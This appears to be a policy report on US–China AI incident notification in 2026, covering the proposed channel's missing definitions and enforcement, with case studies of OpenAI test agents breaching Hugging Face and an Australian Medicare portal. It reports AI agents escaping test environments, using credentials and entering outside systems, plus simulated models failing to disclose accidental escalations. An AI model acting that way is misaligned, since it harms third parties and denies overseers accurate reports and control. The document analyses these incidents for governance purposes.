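# AI security incident reporting between rival states without shared definitions or enforcement

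## What incident reports between states are and what they are for

Incident reporting between states means one government telling another that something dangerous has happened or is about to happen. Governments do it for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks, missile launches and close encounters between warships, sometimes under treaties and sometimes under looser understandings. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to extend the practice to artificial intelligence, with a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The published texts do not define a serious incident or provide any way to check or compel a report. There is no agreed definition of "AI security incident", but a workable one is an event in which an AI system's action, failure, theft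 or misuse harms or threatens a state's security.

Suppose technicians at a hospital group find an AI agent in their network. An agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out many steps by itself. This one has copied passwords and is moving towards the servers behind the intensive-care monitors. Some of its traffic leads back to a company in a rival state. Within a few hours, somebody has to tell the head of government whether this is an attack. It could be one, or it could be a test that escaped its test environment, a customer's badly configured tool, or a criminal renting a foreign model.

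The hospital probably can't settle the question from its own records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the harmful actions while the company that runs the model holds the logs tying them to an account, so neither can make the link alone, whether the incident is an accident or a crime. The paper's real example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing (700 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Hugging Face detected and contained the intruders, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. The explanation emerged only when the two American companies, which were free to talk to each other, connected their investigations.

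The same uncertainty is more dangerous between rivals. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warns that governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, so an accident could set off retaliation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts incidents into accidental and adversarial ones and matches responses to them, but acknowledges that it offers no method for telling them apart at the moment of detection. The rival government itself may be the quickest source of an answer, provided it knows what happened, makes contact and is believed.

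### Warning, reassurance and learning

An incident report from a rival state can warn the recipient so that it can protect itself, reassure it that an accident was not an attack, or help others learn to avoid the same failure. These purposes require quite different messages, although people tend to talk about "incident reporting" as if it were one activity.

One purpose of an incident report is to warn. For example, a criminal group might steal the weights of a model that is good at hacking, meaning the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and the government of the country where the theft took place might tell its rival. The rival needs to know what the model can do, which weaknesses it tends to exploit and what its activity looks like on a network. This warning is most useful in the first hours, even if parts of it later prove wrong. The receiving government must also be able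 to share it with organizations such as hospitals and banks, which need the information to defend themselves. The sender will want to say as little as possible about how the thieves got in.

A report meant to reassure needs much less content. "The agent in your hospital is ours, it escaped from a test, and we are shutting it down" would be enough if it arrived before officials had decided how to respond. A private message to a few people is usually better than a public one, since publicity makes it harder for the injured government not to respond. But a government behind a real attack would have every reason to send the same message. To be believed, the sender has to include something an attacker would be reluctant to give up, such as the agent's logs or a working method for stopping it. An admission is also more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything than if it follows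 an accusation.

Staying silent about an accident also carries a risk, because a rival may see it as deliberate. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives an artificial but useful illustration. Language models played opposing states in simulated nuclear crises, and the simulation sometimes escalated a player's move by accident. At least one such accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models did not disclose their accidents, despite prompting, and their opponents attributed the escalations to hostile character. After an accidental escalation by Claude, GPT-5.2 diagnosed "a consistent escalation bias". Language models are a poor stand-in for a foreign ministry, so the frequencies mean little, but it is easy to imagine people making the same error, since they also tend to assume that harm is intended.

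Reports meant to help others learn from an incident can come later. Some months after the hospital case, the developer works out that its test machine had a live internet connection that staff believed was off. To check their own machines, other laboratories need the full chain of causes, but not the names of the company and the hospital. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. On this view, a record of past failures is valuable even to careful operators. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points to aviation, where people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repetition and not to punish them.

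McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also explains that companies have contributed little to such records because a plaintiff's lawyer could use an honest written account of what went wrong against them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems address this problem by accepting anonymous or confidential reports. Anonymity is harder to arrange between two governments, and a rival that receives a detailed account of an incident's causes learns about the sender's technology as well as its carelessness.

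A single form for all purposes would therefore serve each of them badly. If the form requires a cause, the warning comes late, and if it requires only a headline, nobody learns much. In slides presented at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This is sound advice for reports meant for learning, but it would delay warnings. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* avoids the problem by proposing a dialogue that handles routine information sharing, notification and post-incident review separately, alongside work on shared definitions.

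The American proposal of September 2026 combined at least two of these purposes. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which relays Reuters' reporting, it could include warnings of rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, as well as notice that a country's own autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. A government risks little by sending a warning about somebody else's rogue system. Sending notice about its own system means admitting responsibility, and a government may never do that even if it sends many warnings about others.

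### The basic terms

A notification is a message from one government telling another that an event has happened or is about to happen. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh prefer this word to "reporting", which suggests a company answering to its regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's slides use "incident reporting" in that narrower sense, to mean a formal submission to an authority after the event and within a fixed period. A notification norm is a shared expectation, legally binding or not, that states will notify each other of certain kinds of event. The threshold is the test an event must meet before anyone expects a notification.

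Verification means that another party checks that a report is true and that nothing reportable was left out. The second check is much harder. An inspector can compare a report with server logs, but would have to look everywhere to establish that there was no other incident. Independent detection, the ability of other states or outsiders to discover an event without being told, can partly replace verification and takes less effort. This ability varies greatly with the kind of event. The hospital found its intruder unaided, but a model that escapes its operators' control inside the developer's own data centre may leave no trace that anyone abroad could see.

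Enforcement is an agreed penalty or remedy for failing to report or for reporting falsely. Punishment for the incident itself is separate and can undermine enforcement, because a government that expects to be punished for every accident it admits will admit fewer.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as an advance notice or a regular meeting, meant to reduce fear and misreading without limiting weapons or technology. Xiao suggests starting with designated contact points, one of the most modest kinds. These are named offices in each government that send and receive notifications about AI emergencies.

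The term "hotline" causes the most confusion. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) used it two years before the two governments took up the idea, and the press now applies it to the whole channel. A hotline is a means of communication and can exist without a duty to notify, which is a rule about when to communicate. Two governments may keep a hotline open for decades without agreeing on which events call for its use. A duty to notify can also exist without a hotline, since a government can meet even a firm duty through an embassy.

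A hotline alone guarantees little. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow for a hospital with an intruder on its servers. A written duty to answer would not have made anyone pick up the telephone either, but it would have allowed the other side to call the silence a breach.

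### Developers, their governments and the rival

In the hospital case, the rival government may be as surprised as the victim. Private companies build and run many of the most capable models, so a government often cannot report an incident to another state until the developer has told it what happened. The exception is a system that the state itself operates, such as one in an intelligence agency. The government then knows about the incident at once, but it also has the strongest reasons to keep it secret.

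The first stage is still being developed. In October 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. As Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the company itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and a few days later it assigned a senior defence official to design a process for these disclosures.

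China has had some reporting rules for longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists measures from 2023 that require generative AI providers who detect illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly, correct the problem and inform the authorities. That wording is a poor fit for an agent that leaves its test environment without anyone misusing it. But Chinese companies also have duties under data-security and cybersecurity rules that the list omits.

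The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. Only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Only seven had such arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises. The count would miss confidential arrangements, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

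The country with the hospital may well host no leading developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions in that position and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. These provisions cover risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions as well as reporting. Where reporting duties exist, they mostly use channels set up under older regulatory regimes and fall on those who use or sell AI applications, so the company that built the model may have no duty to report to that government.

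Incentives make the first stage worse. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, observe that for most types of incident the developer is almost the only party that can see the hazard before harm occurs, and has the least institutional reason to report it. They take this as an argument for compulsory reporting. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) sketches a possible compulsory American system that borrows from nuclear power and aviation. Xiao describes a related split on both sides of the Pacific, where companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

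All this makes a rival's silence hard to interpret. A rival that says nothing about the agent in the hospital may be hiding an attack or covering up an accident, or its officials may be learning about it from the news. Elmgren and Koh accept that governments' poor visibility into domestic incidents could cause confusion, but they still recommend building the channel now because waiting for national systems to mature may take too long. That seems right for warnings about things a government does know. Reassurances are less reliable, because an official who says "it was not ours" may be sincere but mistaken.

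### Kinds of missing definition and missing enforcement

Two governments can lack shared definitions in several ways. The mildest is to have no common word, and a glossary can resolve most differences of this kind. The Trump administration, for example, now prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" when describing its dialogue with China. McGregor reports that specialists disagree too, with the cybersecurity and general safety communities wanting different things from an incident report. McGregor also reports that H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a long list of related terms, including hazards, failures, accidents and adverse events.

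The lack of a common threshold is a more fundamental problem. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property in a way that calls for "an urgent large-scale response". The World Internet Conference counts an event that directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. An AI agent that has entered one hospital's network and so far only copied passwords might be too small an incident for the first definition. It meets the second only if the copying already counts as an infringement or a loss. The hospital's government would want a telephone call in either case. States would have to negotiate a threshold, because each will consider which of its own embarrassing incidents it would cover.

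Governments that use the same word and the same threshold may still judge an event differently. Gomez and colleagues applied one set of criteria to ten incidents, sorting them into those to escalate internationally, those that merit an alert and those to discard. They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. A government with better intelligence could apply the same criteria and reach the opposite result. The team says that other assessors might resolve some of its judgement calls differently, and rival governments with something to hide would probably disagree more.

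A government can warn another about an incident without shared definitions or enforcement. It can describe what happened in plain words and let the recipient decide what to call it. Definitions matter more when a government doesn't report an incident, because without an agreed threshold for reporting, the aggrieved side cannot show that the other should have reported it.

"Without enforcement" is ambiguous too. An arrangement may allow inspection but set no penalty, so a government caught concealing an incident faces only damage to its reputation and whatever response others choose. Or it may set a penalty but allow no inspection, so the penalty applies only if someone discovers the incident independently. Discovery is likely if the incident involves an AI agent in a foreign hospital, but much less likely if someone quietly steals model weights.

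Elmgren and Koh recommend a voluntary channel for communication only, with no shared definitions or enforceable commitments. Governments have sometimes reported incidents on such terms, and theories of compliance try to explain why. The government whose AI agent is in the hospital's systems would decide alone whether to call, weighing the embarrassment of admitting it against the chance that the other side guesses wrong about what happened.

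## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel that would at least give either government a way to contact the other about an AI incident. The channel came out of an official dialogue on AI that had met once, in 2024, and then lapsed for more than two years.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*), but they seem to have wanted different things from it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and approached AI as a problem of national security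 and technology governance. China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. In August 2024 a Chinese press release indicated that a second round would follow (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it never took place.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation on 19 May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the lead American official on relations with China, thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. But in July, Quartz reported that the two sides had yet to settle the dates, place, agenda or delegations, and that China would need another month to decide which ministries to send.

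The talks finally took place in New York on 19–20 September, days before Xi's state visit and after a summer in which AI agents had broken into several outside systems. After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the risks he had in mind included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

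The White House announced an agreement late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. Bessent discussed the subject again in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The same article described the coming summit in Shenzhen as an attempt to bring the hotline closer to completion.

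It is hard to tell whether the summit did so. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, Global Times (2026) reported. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Neither account gives a start date, a contact point or a definition for the incident channel.

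Both governments had also promised another exchange in the AI dialogue during November, but there appears to be no public report of a separate session between officials. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange. However, the presidents are unlikely to have settled practical details such as which officials would answer calls about an incident.

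Their next chance is the G20 summit near Miami on 14–15 December. On 4 December Trump said only that China would be represented in some form, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). A day later AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump had told Fox News that Xi planned to attend. The summit's agenda may not help the channel much, because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

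### The two texts compared

Each government's list of outcomes describes the agreement on AI in three sentences. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, in which the agreement appears between cooperation on narcotics and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording.

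| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits | The sides "agree on the establishment of" an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The sides "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
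| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such clause |

The two versions are similar enough that officials probably worked from a common draft. Both refer to a "next" exchange because the New York talks, reported in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had already taken place. Both treat the channel as not yet built.

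In his proposal of 20 September, Bessent spoke of a "notification mechanism", whereas both texts refer to a "communication channel". Only the earlier phrase implies that anyone is expected to notify. His proposal also covered only incidents that could affect national security, a limit that neither text includes. China may have resisted the stronger wording, or the drafters may simply have wanted something short, but the public record doesn't show which.

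The most visible difference, "SI" (superintelligence) against "AI", matters less than it seems to because the Trump administration uses "SI" as a new name for the same technology. Under an executive order of 29 September, federal agencies must write "SI" in place of "AI" in correspondence, policy and other non-statutory documents, as Goel (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*. "Superintelligence" already had an established meaning, a hypothetical machine that exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out before the agreement. Under that meaning, the American text might not cover an ordinary AI agent loose in a hospital network.

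Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the ministry respected the American choice without adopting it. An American duty officer would still understand a Chinese message about an "AI incident".

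American legislation could change which incidents US officials think the channel covers. The executive order also called for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. If Congress eventually defined the term to cover only the most capable models, American officials might decide that an incident involving a cheap agent built on an older model fell outside the channel's scope, while their Chinese counterparts still expected a call about it. For now, the bigger problem is that both texts use the word "incident" without defining it.

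### What the texts leave out

An official in Washington or Beijing who wanted to use the channel would find no answer in either text to some basic questions:

- How serious does an incident have to be? Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' article on the Shenzhen talks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.
- Which office sends a message and which one receives it? Bessent negotiated the channel, but that does not mean the Treasury will staff it at night.
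- How soon must the first message go out? There is no deadline for a notification, nor a date for the channel to open, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) observed.
- What must the message contain, and does it go by telephone or in writing? Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give.
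- Do AI developers have to supply the information? Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the private sector was a missing element.
- May the recipient publish what it learns, pass it to hospitals and banks, or use it to justify sanctions?
- What happens if one side finds out about an incident that the other kept quiet?

The question about developers would be difficult even if both governments wanted to answer it. Large American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. According to Goel, they promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assign internal teams to the safeguards, hire outside auditors and set up independent board committees. These measures might help a company notice an incident, but they do not oblige it to prepare information that the government could pass to China.

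The governments may have agreed on parts of the channel that the published texts don't describe. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions also appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA points out, though Bessent says the presidents agreed to it.

Some parts of a United States–China incident channel could more plausibly exist unannounced than others. Governments have good reason to keep the names and numbers of contact points private, so their absence from a press release is little evidence that they don't exist. A confidential annex could set the threshold for reporting. A duty on developers could not stay secret for long, because the companies would have to know about it. An agreed penalty for failing to report is the least likely part, given what American officials have said about international control of AI.

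The limited evidence suggests that most of the details did not exist in September. When Bessent proposed the mechanism, he did not explain how it would work, and the White House announced the agreement five days later. In mid-November the press was still describing the hotline as an idea that the leaders hoped to advance.

Unofficial talks have laid some groundwork for a threshold. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes these talks, in which experts from both countries worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared their definitions of "loss of control". They also ran exercises on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Their conclusions are not binding, but officials who wanted shared terms could build on them.

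The Chinese list of outcomes separately records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and military officials met again in November to discuss the subject. If a military AI system caused an incident, an official would have to guess whether to use the military line or the AI channel. Two partly overlapping channels may be safer than one, but only if the people answering each know about both.

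### What each government wants

Bessent has described the American aim in terms of shared threats. In May he said the dialogue should aim to halt the spread of powerful models to non-state actors, and after the New York talks he spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. Other American officials have focused more on limiting what the talks can become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump has been less consistent. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but Mint relays a Fox News report from the same day in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national rules, which would make the statements compatible.

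China's stated aims are broader and its agenda is vaguer. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should guard against AI misuse together, and has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. Before the New York talks, Chinese officials wanted technical rather than political discussions. But Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, concedes that China had not set out clear public objectives for the dialogue by early September, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda.

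The two governments agreed in September to base their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi took fairness to mean that neither country should seek "unilateral absolute advantage". His remarks appear in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid China Daily supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Trump, by contrast, has said that the main thing in AI is to beat China.

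On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Treasury, which was negotiating the incident channel, had written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint. The United States still licenses some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 processors, but Bessent said there had been few orders because China is developing competing chips.

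The two governments also disagree about whether Chinese companies have been stealing from American ones. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Straits Times reports that China called the accusation "groundless". Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry had already accused the United States of double standards.

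This dispute matters because the channel has no threshold for what counts as an incident. If model theft counts, American officials could use the channel to repeat accusations that China has already rejected, and Chinese officials might soon stop treating its messages as warnings. If theft does not count, neither government has agreed to warn the other when criminals steal a dangerous model. A workable rule might cover stolen model weights and exclude distillation, but the published texts contain no hint of such a rule.

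Each side has also suspected that talk of AI danger is a trick to help the other. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused the head of Anthropic of "fearmongering" to help America stay ahead, according to ChinaTechNews. Both have since softened their tone, but a government with this suspicion could easily read a warning about a dangerous new capability as an attempt to slow its AI development.

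### The dispute over the talks

Specialists publicly disagree mainly about how far the talks should go, since even sceptics tend to accept a hotline. In *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit in May, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, supports dialogue, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limits on AI. The paper cites two treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building an enormous weapons programme. R Street argues that limits on AI could fail in both ways, because nobody can measure AI capability as inspectors could measure a ship's tonnage, and a research programme that breaks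 the rules looks just like one that keeps them.

This is a strong argument against a treaty that caps what AI companies may build, but a weaker one against a duty to notify. A country that honours such a duty can still train whatever models it likes, so its rival does not gain a lead in capability by cheating. The honest side gives away information and suffers some embarrassment, and these losses could still be serious if only one side reports. R Street's point about detection also applies to incidents that stay inside a developer's own laboratories.

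Xiao starts from the same distrust but sees the danger of mistaking an accident for an attack as a reason for practical cooperation. R Street would presumably accept the emergency contact points that Xiao wants to begin with. But Xiao then wants shared expectations for testing models before release, protected categories of infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and hopes that the contact points will grow into more formal crisis mechanisms. R Street worries about this gradual growth because the naval treaty and the weapons convention also started with talking.

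In The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A Chinese specialist whose views AI Safety in China summarises also considers a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, such as talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve the discussions. If he is right, the channel could lose support in Washington just as Chinese models catch up, when both governments would have more dangerous systems to warn each other about.

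R Street and Xiao agree that engineers and scientists should take part in the talks. R Street criticizes China for sending diplomats to the earlier talks and the United States for now putting the Treasury in charge. The criticism of China is only partly fair, because Geopolitechs lists the science and technology ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator among the agencies that took part in a supporting role. The criticism of the United States is stronger. Bessent has the authority to make a deal with He Lifeng, but someone with technical expertise will eventually have to decide whether a set of server logs shows an accident.

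Xiao also recommended that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and events in November partly tested this advice. The United States imposed its remote-access chip rule three days before the presidents met, but they still talked about AI. This suggests that contact between leaders is less easily disrupted than Xiao feared. However, the officials' own session seems not to have taken place, although there is no evidence that the rule was the reason.

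Harjani, the researcher in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up a notification mechanism but mainly doubts whether they would use it effectively. A firmer expectation that each side will notify the other might help, and it would not limit anyone's AI development. But Kratsios and Trump have objected to "control" of AI in such general terms that their administration could find even a modest duty to report an accident politically hard to accept.

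## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026, and who was told

In 2026 several AI developers found that their agents had entered outside computer systems. No victim is known to have been a rival government, but the cases show how soon a developer learns what its agents have done and who is then told. Two cases have detailed records: the July intrusion into Hugging Face, and an earlier break-in at a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agents in both.

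| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, in a later review of its records |
| OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Authorities heard | By 16 July, when Hugging Face had told law enforcement | 15 September (cyber agency), about 19 September (Prime Minister's office) |
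| Public heard | 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 23 September |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Most of the Australian dates come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts these in order. Some American accounts date the Australian break-in to 18 June because of the time difference.

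### The victim that noticed

By the time Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and had concluded that an autonomous system of agents carried out the whole intrusion. It did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them. The commercial models it first tried for the analysis were little help because their safety filters did not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

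Hugging Face naturally wrote about an "attacker". On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. The next day, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". For five days the public evidence had suggested a crime, and Hugging Face could not have corrected that impression from its own logs.

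On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert drew OpenAI staff to odd activity inside the company's research systems, which they did not yet connect with the news about Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI machine during its own investigation. Once the companies compared these details, they connected the activity at OpenAI with the intrusion at Hugging Face within the day.

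Even then, the two companies' first public accounts described different routes into the system, as The Record pointed out. The companies were on good terms, so they could leave the discrepancy to their engineers. An investigator in a hostile state might have suspected a cover story.

It is harder to say when OpenAI first knew something was wrong. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, but the people leading the response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI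 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Any rule that requires a developer to report what it "knows" will have to specify whose knowledge counts.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July. That period covers the break-in but not the earlier warnings or the week in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The security firm CrowdStrike also validated key findings, but it did so while advising OpenAI and its lawyers.

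### The victim that did not notice

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered Australia's Medicare portal before dawn on 19 June. No Australian system raised an alert. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, four weeks later.

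OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. It described a "security vulnerability", admitted that one of OpenAI's models had used it, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. After the weekend, on 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, according to Information Age and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email.

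OpenAI seems to have used its existing procedure for reporting software flaws. Technology companies are used to telling each other about such flaws and can do it quickly. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software, one day after responders had found the damage. No comparable routine existed for telling a foreign government that an agent had been inside its server, so the company sent what amounted to a bug report, and the agency handled it as one.

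The two sides had much more senior contacts available. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then the security team had known about the incident for weeks, but there is no evidence that Altman knew. If he had not been told, a direct line between leaders would not have helped.

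Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, as quoted in Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. If he was right, the US government, a close intelligence ally, had not warned Australia before then either, most likely because American officials did not know about the breach.

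ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Albanese's public complaint was about the delay. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) covered the company's apology a few days later. Whether this was espionage hardly seems to have come up. Australia never had to guess what had happened, because it first heard of the break-in through the developer's admission. That probably made the developer's explanation easier to believe, although an ally was also inclined to believe it.

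The extent of the breach remained uncertain for longer than its cause. Three months after the breach, Albanese could not say whether the agent had also entered three other government websites. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among the material the model retrieved. Edison may be wrong, but between rival states a discrepancy like this could make the whole notification look dishonest.

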